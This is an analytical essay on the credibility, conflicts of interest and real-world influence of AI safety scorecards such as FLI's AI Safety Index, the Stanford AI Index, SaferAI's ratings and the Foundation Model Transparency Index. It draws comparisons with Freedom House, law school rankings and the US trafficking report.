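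The political scientists Peter Gourevitch and David Lake argue in *The Credibility of Transnational NGOs* (2012) that a non-governmental organisation needs more than a reputation for virtue to be credible. People who share its values may take its word, but others need different reasons to believe it, such as outside checks on its claims or a real penalty if it is caught misreporting. By this argument, FLI might win over a sceptical company by making its grades easy to check, but not by explaining that it means well.

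FLI publishes its grading sheets, so a hostile reader can test the evidence, but it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so the reader has to take the step from evidence to grade largely on trust. The argument that open evidence makes motives irrelevant therefore works well for the sheets but much less well for the grades.

### What happened with Freedom House

Freedom House, a US non-profit, has rated countries' political rights and civil liberties since the 1970s. Much of its money comes from the US government, and critics have long suspected it of favouring US allies. Nils Steiner tested this in *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias* (2016).

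He could not observe how democratic a country really was, so he used other democracy measures for comparison. In simplified form, the test looks like this:

Freedom House score = a + b × (score on another measure) + c × (closeness to the United States) + error

If Freedom House treats allies like everyone else, c should be about zero. Higher scores mean more freedom, so a positive c means allies get better ratings than the other measure would predict. Steiner found consistent evidence of a substantial bias towards US allies before 1988. The evidence for later years was weaker and less consistent, though some of it suggested the same bias.

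The change has at least two possible explanations. The end of the Cold War reduced the political pressure to see allies as free. At about the same time, Freedom House also moved from ratings produced largely by one researcher, Raymond Gastil, to ratings produced by a team of analysts. The second explanation would be more encouraging for other publishers, since they can change their procedures but not world politics. The timing doesn't show which mattered more.

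The other measures may have biases of their own, which weakens the method. If one of them scores US allies too low, c will be positive even when Freedom House's scores are accurate. Using several measures reduces this risk but can't remove it, since their compilers often read the same sources.

The Freedom House case supports both sides of the argument about declared positions. The suspicion of bias was justified for part of the period, so opponents were right not to take the ratings on trust. But researchers could find the bias and estimate when it was strongest because the ratings were public and covered many countries over many years. Nine AI companies are too few for a useful version of this test, so readers of AI scorecards have to look more closely at the publisher itself.

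### Two indicators tied to FLI

Two of the ten indicators in FLI's information sharing domain concern FLI itself: whether a company endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence and whether it answered FLI's survey.

The survey indicator is fairly easy to defend, since answering the survey does share information. It may still reward a company twice, because the answers can also raise its grades in other domains. The endorsement indicator is harder to justify. A company's attitude to superintelligence is relevant to its safety, but a company could disclose everything about its models and still oppose a ban, and it would then lose credit for openness because it disagrees with FLI's policy.

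The effect is probably small. If reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight, each would be worth 1/60 of the overall score. Suppose a company goes from an F (0) to an A (4.0) on one of them:

4.0 / 60 ≈ 0.07

That would be enough to lift Anthropic to a B- or OpenAI to a C+. The order of the top three companies is less likely to change, because even both indicators together would be worth only 0.13, while Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 and OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27. All three also answered the survey.

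But reviewers set their own weights, so the real effect could be zero or several times larger, and nobody outside FLI can calculate it. FLI could remove the doubt by printing both facts without asking reviewers to grade them. The report would lose no information, and companies could no longer complain that FLI grades them on their support for its campaign.

### FLI's money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has unusually little need to please donors. According to its *Finances* page, it accepts no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Musk did pay for FLI's first research grants, shortly after its founding in 2014.

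Most of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) current wealth comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values his 2021 cryptocurrency gift at $665.8 million. FLI describes the gift as unconditional, treats part of it as an endowment, and says Buterin has no role in its decisions. In 2024, FLI spent about $17 million and received only $85,000 from individual and new donors. In 2025, it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to other organisations and $5.8 million on media and outreach.

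An endowment protects FLI from a donor who dislikes a grade. It also removes financial pressure to do the work well, because FLI could publish a poor index for years without running short of money. In Gourevitch and Lake's terms, the penalty for misreporting would be almost entirely reputational.

Jaan Tallinn has donated to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and has been on its board since it began. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* page said that donors did not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". The current version says that he takes part in decisions as one of five directors, under the same conflict rules as the others.

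Tallinn has also invested in AI companies. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that he had led its $124 million funding round. If he still has a stake, a director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) benefits financially when Anthropic looks safer than its competitors. FLI's finances page mentions his donations but not this investment. Victoria Krakovna, whom FLI also listed as a board member in 2024, has worked as a researcher at Google DeepMind.

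These ties deserve attention because they favour the companies that came first and third, but there are good reasons to doubt that they decided the ranking. Outside reviewers give the grades, SaferAI's separate study also put Anthropic first, and FLI has publicly condemned Anthropic, which it would be unlikely to do if it were protecting an investment. FLI should still disclose directors' interests in graded companies beside the scores, because readers who learn about them elsewhere will wonder what else it has left out.

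### FLI's reviewers

The Future of Life Institute says it chose its seven reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", probably meaning conflicts involving the companies. At least two of the reviewers lead organisations that receive money from the institute.

Sneha Revanur is the founder and president of Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute lists a $250,000 grant to Encode on its *Encode* (2025) page. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was president pro tempore of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). The institute lists a $1.95 million grant to the association on its *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) page.

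Encode and the association both appear in the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *2024 Grants*, and the association appears again in its *2025 Grants*. FLI publishes the grants, but not where readers of the index would see them. In the index, Revanur's biography mentions Encode but not its grant, and Russell's does not mention the association. The grant lists contain only highlights, so there may be other ties.

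A grant doesn't show that anyone changed a grade. Both reviewers had strong views on AI risk, and FLI may well have funded their organisations because it agreed with them. But it is fair to ask how much two reviewers could matter. Suppose all seven graded every domain and these two graded every company a full letter too harshly. The overall scores would then be too low by

2 × 1.0 / 7 ≈ 0.29

Correcting for this would raise Anthropic to 2.95, a B-, and OpenAI to 2.57, a C+. The order would stay the same because the error is the same for every company. If only four people graded each domain, including these two, the error would be 0.5 and Anthropic would get a B. Even under that rather extreme assumption, no company would come close to an A.

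The panel's shared outlook could influence its grades more than the grants do. The index's web page quotes two reviewers, both harshly critical of the companies. Russell writes that companies plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", and David Krueger of the University of Montreal calls the lack of credible safety plans "scandalous". They may have reached these views by studying the evidence. But if no one on the panel thinks the companies are doing a reasonable job, readers can't tell whether someone who does would give much higher grades.

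The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) covers directors, officers, committee members and staff, but does not mention the people who grade companies for the index. Those it covers must disclose any conflict and leave the room before the vote. The policy mainly concerns transactions that might benefit insiders, such as hiring a director's company. The institute could add a rule requiring reviewers to declare grants, jobs, investments and paid advice, and could publish their declarations next to their biographies.

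### Removing the existential safety domain

FLI's concern with superintelligence is most visible in its existential safety domain, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Readers who find this danger far-fetched might want to know how the companies rank without that domain.

The published figures allow a good estimate. FLI averages six domain scores, so multiplying the overall score by six gives their sum. Subtracting the existential safety score and dividing by five gives the new average:

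new score = (6 × overall score − existential safety score) / 5

FLI publishes only a letter grade for each domain, so the score to subtract is approximate. The letters appear to be rounded down. Meta's six letters, for example, average 1.05 at their usual values, but its overall score is 1.32. Rounding to the nearest grade could not produce a gap that large. A D+ could therefore be anything from 1.3 to just under 1.7.

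Anthropic got a D+ in the removed domain, so its new score is between (15.96 − 1.7) / 5 and (15.96 − 1.3) / 5, or 2.85 and 2.93. The last column of the table also removes information sharing, the domain that contains the two indicators tied to FLI.

| Company | Published score | Without existential safety | Without either domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.85 to 2.93 | 2.64 to 2.84 |
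| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.40 to 2.48 | 2.25 to 2.42 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.15 to 2.21 | 1.94 to 2.09 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.44 to 1.58 | 1.38 to 1.66 |

The top four keep their order in both cases. Among the other five companies, removing existential safety could change only the order of Z.ai and Alibaba, which were 0.01 apart. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI does not shrink noticeably and might grow.

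The letter grades are less stable. If existential safety were excluded, Anthropic would get a B- and OpenAI a C+, each one step higher, while Google DeepMind would keep its C. A critic can therefore fairly say that FLI's priorities make the leading companies look somewhat worse, but not that they put Anthropic first.

This test is limited because the same reviewers graded the other domains, so a reviewer who favours Anthropic or dislikes the whole industry would have affected those grades too. Removing one of FLI's domains also can't show how the companies would have done on subjects FLI left out. A publisher with different concerns might have included a domain for discrimination or for the working conditions of people who label data.

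### The Stanford AI Index

The AI Index declares fewer opinions than FLI does and has closer ties to companies. Stanford HAI presents it as independent and notes that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data in the field. Several such organisations also help produce the AI Index.

Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026) lists the supporting partners as Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the data firm Quid and the IT company Infosys. The AI Index's partner page gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much of the project Google or any other partner funds. Open Philanthropy also gave FLI general support grants of $100,000 to $250,000 a year between 2017 and 2020, as Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* shows. The grants were modest, but a shared funder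 is another reason not to assume that the two publishers are entirely separate.

Five of the 18 members of the 2026 edition's steering committee were affiliated with a company: Anthropic, Google, Salesforce, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs or the bank JPMorgan Chase. Committee members also contribute to chapters, and those from Salesforce and AI21 Labs, which both build language models, contributed to the chapter on technical performance.

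The committee has since changed. By November 2026, Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* listed Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of Salesforce Research, as a co-chair. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had moved to emeritus status. Clark was a co-chair from 2019 to 2024, so for some of those years a founder of a frontier company helped lead the best-known report on the industry.

Involving such people is useful because companies have data and technical knowledge that universities lack. Committee members from rival companies also each have a reason to object if another company gets special treatment. The 2026 edition contains findings that must have been unwelcome to its sponsors, including that the most capable systems are among the least transparent and that independent tests do not always confirm developers' results.

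Sponsors could still influence what the AI Index leaves out. The Index doesn't grade companies, and it would be difficult to start while Google and OpenAI, two of the companies it would grade, are supporting partners. Nothing indicates that either company ever asked it not to. But editors can avoid a topic because they expect a sponsor to object, and outsiders couldn't tell if that had happened.

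Data suppliers raise a similar issue. The 2026 edition thanks GitHub and LinkedIn, both owned by Microsoft, and the consulting firm McKinsey, which sells advice on AI. An unflattering chart might make a supplier less helpful the following year. Stanford HAI could make its claim to independence more convincing by disclosing what each partner contributes and who can see or comment on chapters before release.

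### SaferAI and the FMTI

SaferAI's clearest conflict concerns G42, whose safety framework it helped to write. G42 then came third in SaferAI's ranking.

G42 could have scored well without any favouritism. If SaferAI advised G42 to include the things it considers important, an honest scorer using SaferAI's criteria would give the result a good score, which would partly measure how far G42 followed SaferAI's advice. An outsider could use SaferAI's published reasons to rescore G42 and see whether the result holds. SaferAI could also leave its clients out of the ranking or have someone else score them. Its criteria feed into FLI's index as well, but FLI doesn't grade G42, so this conflict doesn't affect that index.

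Wan and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest in the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. He had no further role in the project, and Rishi Bommasani, another lead author, independently reviewed his contributions.

This is better disclosure than most readers could expect, but it gives only the date the job began. People usually talk to an employer for weeks or months before they start, and a researcher who hopes for a job at Google may already have a reason to be kind to it. The date the talks began would be more informative.

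The scores show no sign of favouritism. Google lost 6 points between 2024 and 2025, compared with 5 for Anthropic, 2 for Amazon and 14 for OpenAI. Double scoring also makes it harder for one person to help a company unnoticed. An advisory board and outside AI researchers had reviewed the indicators beforehand.

The FMTI's greater weakness is its dependence on companies. Its best evidence comes from reports that companies write about themselves, so the team needs them to take part again in the next edition. That could tempt the team to choose indicators that companies can easily meet. In 2025 it instead made many indicators harder to meet. This is decent evidence that needing companies' cooperation has not made the team lenient, although fewer companies had agreed to cooperate.

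These reports also share contributors. Nestor Maslej, who led the 2025 edition of the AI Index, is an author of the 2025 FMTI, and Bommasani contributed to the responsible AI chapter of the 2026 AI Index. The two Stanford publications therefore don't provide independent confirmation when they agree on how secretive companies have become.

### Which safeguards would help

No procedure will make a campaigner neutral. Some would let a sceptic see how much the publisher's views affected the result.

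| Safeguard | What it would reveal or prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish each reviewer's grades without names | One or two people moving an average; consistent favouritism | Readers may guess who gave which grades |
| Hide company names from graders | Grades based on reputation | Experts recognise well-known policies |
| Put critics on the panel | A severity that all the other graders share | The publisher still chooses the critics |
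| Fix indicators before collecting evidence | Questions chosen to produce a result | The questions can still be one-sided |
| Let companies reply before publication | Factual errors | Well-staffed companies can argue more |
| Keep a public corrections log | Quiet changes to scores | Covers only errors that someone finds |

Publishing each reviewer's grades would probably help FLI most, because readers can't currently check that part of the process. Reviewers may fear being identified, especially on a panel of seven where some people grade only certain domains. As a compromise, FLI could also publish the overall scores recalculated without the grades of the two reviewers whose organisations it funds. Readers could then see whether those two made a difference, but could work out at most their combined effect, not how either one graded.

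Adding a critic to the panel would change the average scores only slightly. If an eighth reviewer graded every company a full letter higher than the rest, the scores would rise by 1/8 of a letter grade. The main benefit would come when critics agreed with the other reviewers. If a reviewer who considers talk of existential risk overblown still gave Mistral an F for governance, that grade would be much harder to dismiss as FLI's opinion. Such critics might refuse to join, in which case FLI could ask the graded companies to jointly nominate one reviewer. That would also make it harder for the companies to complain about the panel.

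Hiding company names would work poorly for the top-ranked companies, because experts know their safety frameworks very well. It could work better for individual pieces of evidence. For example, a reviewer could grade three whistleblowing policies with the names removed, even if they would recognise the same companies' safety frameworks.

FLI carried over all but two indicators from the previous edition, which gives it some of the benefit of fixing indicators in advance. Critics can more easily challenge the two new ones, on major incidents and military use, because FLI already knew broadly which companies had been in the news for each when it added them. FLI could avoid this by announcing new indicators an edition ahead. It would then have to wait about six months to grade an important new issue, but it could still report the facts in the meantime.

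A right of reply is more urgent for accuracy than for fairness between companies. The FMTI team's experience shows that companies can supply a great deal of information that researchers missed. To limit lobbying, FLI could send each company its grading sheet without the grades and allow two weeks for factual corrections. It should then publish the replies so that readers can see what each company asked for.

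The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invites corrections by e-mail on its web page for the index, but the page has no corrections log. Adding one would be the easiest of these measures. The first entry could be the passage that lists OpenAI's grade as C+, when the scorecard lists it as C.

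## Whether companies, governments and the press act on the reports

A scorecard can be accurate and fair without changing anything at the companies it grades. Companies also revise their policies because of new laws, lawsuits, scandals and pressure from staff, so an improvement that follows a bad grade may have another cause. Researchers have studied this problem in ratings of firms, law schools and governments, where there are enough cases to compare, but there is much less evidence on AI companies.

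### How a grade could change a company

The most obvious way for a report to influence a company is through its reputation. Stelling and colleagues expect companies to respond to public evaluation particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. An engineer with several job offers might turn down a company that got an F. Investors could read a low grade as a warning of lawsuits, and a bank buying a customer service model could ask why one supplier has no safety framework. Regulators could use the grades to choose which company to examine first.

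A report can also help people inside a company who already want a change. For example, a manager who has argued for a public whistleblowing policy can use the report to show that a competitor has published one. That makes it harder for colleagues to call the idea impractical.

To know whether a report caused a change, one has to estimate what the company would have done without it. A company's statement that it changed a policy because of a score would be useful evidence, and internal records from the time would be better. Researchers can also compare practices that a report graded with similar practices that it ignored:

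estimated effect = change in graded practices − change in ungraded practices

Suppose a company starts disclosing 12 of 40 facts that an index scores, and 4 of 40 similar facts outside the index. This suggests that a general trend towards openness accounts for about 4 of the 12, and the index may explain the other 8. But the pattern would look much the same if the company had merely shifted its effort to whatever earned points, so researchers also need to check whether the practices that the index doesn't score got worse.

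Comparing graded companies with ungraded ones is harder in AI because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades most of the leading developers, leaving few similar companies ungraded, and because California and the EU introduced new laws during the same period.

### Firms, law schools and governments

Ratings of companies' environmental records offer a better test because they cover so many firms. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred firms rated by an agency that advises socially minded investors. They expected poorly rated firms to respond most, especially if improvement was cheap or likely to benefit them. Poorly rated firms did later improve more than others.

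The study used the agency's decision to expand its coverage. The firms added this way had not been chosen because they were already cleaning up, which makes it more plausible that the ratings had an effect. But a firm with a terrible record has more room to improve, and some firms do better after an unusually bad year whatever anyone publishes.

Ratings may also affect unrated firms. *Can ratings have indirect effects* found that firms often emitted less pollution when more of their peers were rated. The size of the change depended on whether a firm was itself rated, whether its rating was good or bad, and often on competition and regulation. If unrated firms react too, comparing them with rated firms will understate the effect of ratings.

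Law schools are the best-known example of how powerful rankings can be and how they can be gamed. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder drew on interviews at US law schools that the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. They call it reactivity when people change their behaviour because somebody is measuring it. Schools spent more on things that counted towards their rank, such as scholarships for applicants with high test scores.

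Some law schools also tried to raise their rankings in ways that didn't improve legal education. They moved students with low test scores into part-time programmes that the ranking didn't count, or gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates.

Rankings can also create the differences they are meant to measure. If one of two nearly equal schools ranks slightly higher, it attracts stronger applicants and has a real advantage by the next edition. In data from 1996 to 2003, a law school's rank significantly affected where students applied and whom schools admitted, which fits this account. FLI's index could work similarly if a high grade helped a company recruit safety researchers.

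The most detailed numbers come from a yearly report, published by the US State Department since 2001, that ranks other countries on how they fight human trafficking. It puts the best performers in Tier 1 and the worst in Tier 3, and in 2004 it added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons used data from 2000 to 2011 to test whether countries were more likely to outlaw all forms of trafficking once they appeared in the report.

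Their model estimates the rate h at which countries without such a law pass one:

h = h₀ × exp(b × R + effects of other factors)

R is 1 if the country is in the report and 0 if it isn't, and h₀ is the baseline rate. The rate for listed countries is exp(b) times the rate for unlisted ones, and estimates of exp(b) were between 3.6 and 3.9. If an unlisted country had a 3% chance of passing a law in any year, a listed one would have a chance of about 11%. Over five years, the chances would be 14% and 44%. Given the standard errors, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 7, so the direction of the association is much more certain than its size.

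| Status in the US report | Likelihood of passing a law in a given year, compared with countries not in the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 (best) | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times, with weak evidence of any difference |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 (worst) | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The jump between Tier 2 and the watch list suggests that governments care a lot about falling below a visible threshold. A country's likelihood of passing a law had roughly doubled by the third year after it first dropped to the watch list or Tier 3, but the effect in the first year was too small to distinguish from chance. It may therefore be too early to judge how companies will respond to the failing grades that FLI published in July 2026.

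Kelley and Simmons found little sign that the State Department had singled out countries that were about to act anyway. Whether a country entered the report depended mainly on how much information was available and how serious its trafficking problem was. Countries with low ratings tended to have more corruption and a weaker rule of law, which should make reform less likely. The results also held without the EU countries and without the report's first four years. Kelley and Simmons acknowledge that their study can't prove that the report caused the laws.

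It also measures only whether governments pass laws, and a government can pass one to escape the watch list and then barely enforce it. An AI company could similarly publish a policy that its managers ignore.

A non-profit has less power than the US government, which since 2004 has backed the ratings in its human trafficking report with a threat to withhold foreign aid. The threat rarely led to sanctions, and the report seemed to influence even countries that received no US aid, so money can't fully explain its effect. But the State Department, which publishes the report, also has embassies, publicity and diplomatic influence. Kelley and Simmons leave open whether rankings by private publishers work as well.

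### Disclosures that did not last

The best evidence that a report has changed what AI companies do comes from the second edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that the FMTI team had also scored in 2023 disclosed something new. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* concludes only that the index "likely contributes" to greater transparency, which is cautious, since companies disclosed the new information in reports that the team had asked them to write.

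AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half of their points from the new information. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models. Others explained how they enforced their rules for users. Wan and colleagues add that companies set up internal procedures to produce the reports, which suggests that at least some staff had to find out things they could previously ignore.

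Some of the improvement involved no change in conduct. Several companies gained points for data labour by stating that they didn't use human workers to create training data. That information is useful to outsiders, but disclosing it didn't improve anyone's working conditions.

Some of the new openness was also temporary. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model took 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and it estimated the carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures, yet it still scored 66 and finished among the top three. The FMTI's new indicators explain part of the general fall in scores, but not why a company would stop publishing its energy use. One possible reason is that each new flagship model requires a new set of disclosures, so a company has to decide again whether they are worth the effort.

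Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking of 13 companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that these larger companies want to avoid a very low rank but have no strong incentive to be highly transparent. This would fit the trafficking study, where governments responded most to falling below a threshold. However, finishing in the middle is weak evidence of the companies' motives. Meta and OpenAI also fell from first and second in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025 among the six companies in all three editions.

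IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which took the top three places in the 2025 index, all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers often need documentation for their own lawyers and auditors. If that is why these companies disclose more, pressure from customers may be improving transparency more than the index is. The FMTI team could find out by asking each company who else had requested the same information.

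### Who answers FLI's survey

FLI treats replies to its survey as a sign that companies take the index seriously. Cumming, announcing the Winter 2025 edition for FLI, called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency". Kulp (2025) reports in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not answer that survey.

The number of companies that answered stayed at five in Summer 2026, because Meta had started to reply and xAI had stopped. The share that answered fell from 63% to 56% because FLI had added a ninth company. Participation is still higher than in the early editions.

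Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the replies showed companies cared. He may be right, but he has an interest in saying so, and he names no company or decision in the quotation. An account from a safety manager at one of the companies would be better evidence.

Tegmark gave Kulp a more specific example, Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy. Nearly half of FLI's questions concern whistleblowing, so the survey could well have prompted Google to share details. But California had recently passed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, so Google had another reason to pay attention to the subject. Openness about the policy also doesn't show that Google treats its critics any differently.

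Bad grades can also drive companies away. In the trafficking study, Kelley and Simmons argue that shaming officials works only if they care what the rater thinks of them. Mistral apparently does not care much about FLI's opinion. It repeated its objection that the index penalises open models, and told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was also a risk. A company that rejects the standard has little reason to work towards a better grade. xAI answered the winter survey, got a D and then stopped answering. The grade may have put it off, but many other things could explain its silence.

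FLI gives each company recommendations for improving its safety practices and its score, which makes the index more useful both to companies that want to improve and to those that only want points. Some of the advice would be hard to follow with paperwork alone. In winter, reviewers told OpenAI to do more to prevent suicide and psychosis among users and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims. Other advice could be easier to game because a company can publish a document without changing what its staff do, as EleutherAI warned in its critique of the FMTI.

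FLI could use these recommendations to measure its influence. In each edition, it could list the previous recommendations, say which ones each company had carried out, and print the company's explanation. Readers could then check whether the company had announced a change before FLI recommended it, or whether a law required it.

### Weaker promises under scrutiny

Several companies weakened their safety commitments after the scorecards began. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their safety frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, which made it possible to compare the old and new texts.

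| Company and revision | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Commits to having outsiders test its safeguards | "May" give outside testers unredacted publications |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Gives doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a danger threshold | Refers to speeding up research from "historical rates" |
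| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Names three bodies that oversee safety decisions | Refers to the "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Has no rule about competitors' risks | Allows a comparison with competitors' risks to justify a release |

Stelling and colleagues lowered the companies' scores on the criteria these changes affected. They note that a company may simplify its public documents while its internal practice stays the same or improves. But outsiders can hold a company only to what it publishes.

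In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its framework's promise to pause development unilaterally. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, it published extensive reasons, which deserves some credit because critics can respond to them.

According to Axios, FLI's reviewers described the retreat from pause pledges at Anthropic and its three closest rivals as "moving the goalposts". Yet Anthropic's overall score barely changed, from 2.67 before the retreat to 2.66 after it. Reviewers may have marked the company down for the retreat and up for something else. Anthropic still ranked first, so it had little reason to regret the decision as far as the ranking went.

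Scorecards may still have had some effect, since the companies might have weakened their frameworks further if nobody had been comparing them. But the evidence suggests that other pressures, probably including competition, were stronger. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure a company's risk against what its competitors do, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking their own rules.

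Legal liability may also encourage vague wording. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, and a commitment that begins with "we may" is hard to violate. SaferAI gives such wording a low score, but a company's lawyers might accept losing a few points to avoid a fine. Publishers could discourage such changes by listing every weakened commitment separately from the grades, with the old and new wording side by side.

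### Influence on laws and official decisions

Wan and colleagues state that policymakers incorporated the first FMTI into the EU AI Act's transparency rules for general-purpose models and into the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. This is the strongest claim of official use for any AI scorecard, but it comes from the index's own team.

The first FMTI came out in October 2023, too late to have given European lawmakers the idea of transparency duties for foundation models. The European Parliament had voted for such duties that June. The index could still have influenced details in the two months before negotiators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December. Similar requirements on energy use or computing power would be weak evidence of that influence, because the index took its indicators from existing transparency research that lawmakers could also read.

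An academic report may be more likely to influence a bill directly, since a few congressional staff can draft the bill with the report in front of them. But a bill imposes no duties unless Congress passes it. If either text cited the index, or an official described how the index shaped a particular clause, that would be much better evidence than the team's own statement.

California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice rely on companies' safety frameworks, but not on SaferAI's ratings of them. Florida's partnership with FLI likewise involves the institute's work on harm from chatbots rather than its grades for companies.

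The US government has used private ratings much more directly. Kelley and Simmons describe how the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, chose countries using 17 indicators from outside bodies, including Freedom House. Only countries above the median qualified. A government could similarly buy AI models only from developers with a minimum score on one of the indexes.

A purchasing rule that required a minimum grade would give companies a strong incentive to improve, and an equally strong one to game the index or lobby its publisher. Small errors could also cost a company a contract. FLI moved OpenAI from a C+ to a C over a difference of 0.03 points, which matters little in a newspaper but could disqualify a company if the rule required a C+. A purchasing rule would be safer if it required specific practices, such as a published safety framework, and used the report only as evidence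 that a company had them.

### What newspapers take from the grades

Grades are easy to put in a headline, and Kulp's article for Tech Brew, which Fortune republished, has a headline about Meta, DeepSeek and xAI earning "some of the worst grades possible" on existential safety. The article lists the companies in order and briefly explains that experts graded them using public material and survey answers. It gives much more space to Tegmark's case for regulating AI, including a comparison with the rules for sandwich shops.

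FLI is partly responsible for this. Its winter press release combined the findings with a complaint that AI companies face less regulation than restaurants. The release also listed all eight graded companies as "participating", although only five had answered the survey. A reporter in a hurry could easily conclude that all eight had cooperated. FLI could publish its policy demands separately from the results, so that people who reject the demands could more easily quote the results.

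Axios covered the summer edition better. Its headline was about the weakened commitments, which were more informative than the grades. Axios also noted that FLI has long campaigned on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Readers who distrust FLI therefore got a finding they could check for themselves and a fair warning about the source.

Press reports can get even simple rankings wrong. An AFP report carried by NDTV placed DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth in the Summer 2026 index, but the index places Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. The article also contradicts itself, since it says near the beginning that xAI came seventh, just ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral. NDTV published the text from an automatic feed and states that its staff edited only the headline. Other outlets that use such feeds may have repeated the mistake.

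The error matters more for Z.ai than it would for a company that is in the news every week. The article gave DeepSeek the better rank, although Z.ai had answered FLI's survey and DeepSeek had not. If cooperation is supposed to improve a company's reputation, mistakes like this weaken the incentive to cooperate. FLI could reduce the risk by sending journalists a plain table of ranks and asking news agencies to correct errors.

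Press coverage can still help a report change behaviour. Kelley and Simmons found that countries in the trafficking report got more news coverage of trafficking the following year, and that very good or very bad ratings increased their chance of appearing in a major article. AI companies at the top and bottom of FLI's ranking probably also get more coverage than those in the middle. A company in the middle could weaken a policy and keep its grade, with very little news coverage of the change.

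### The four tests applied to AI reports

| Report | Opponents cite it | Laws or official bodies use it | Companies engage | Others build on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Open; Mistral rejects its approach | Open | Yes, five of nine answered the latest survey | Weak: SaferAI discusses it as earlier work |
| SaferAI ratings | Open | Open | Open; G42's use of SaferAI's advice is a separate matter | Yes, FLI uses its indicators and evidence |
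| FMTI | Weak: EleutherAI used its questions to argue for a higher score | Claimed by its own team | Yes, but fewer companies write reports | Possible, with published scores and a journal paper |
| AI Lab Watch | Open | Open | Open | Yes, FLI used its list of safety research |
| AI Index | Open | Open | Yes, as sponsors, data suppliers and committee members | Possible, with data for download |
| AI Incident Database | Open | Open | Little, since companies report few incidents | Yes, the AI Index and several research teams |

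"Open" means the evidence doesn't settle the question. Hearing transcripts, court filings, regulators' working papers and purchasing documents could contain examples that would change the table.

The AI reports do best on the last test, but much of the reuse happens among the publishers themselves. The AI Incident Database has the strongest case because research teams with different aims analyse its records, including people who criticise how others use the totals. It is also easier for a sceptic to use, because using an entry about a chatbot doesn't require accepting anyone's view of which company is safest.

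EleutherAI's rescoring of BLOOM-Z is the closest example of an opponent relying on a scorecard. But EleutherAI used the FMTI's questions to show that the original score was wrong, and did not treat the index as a source of fact.
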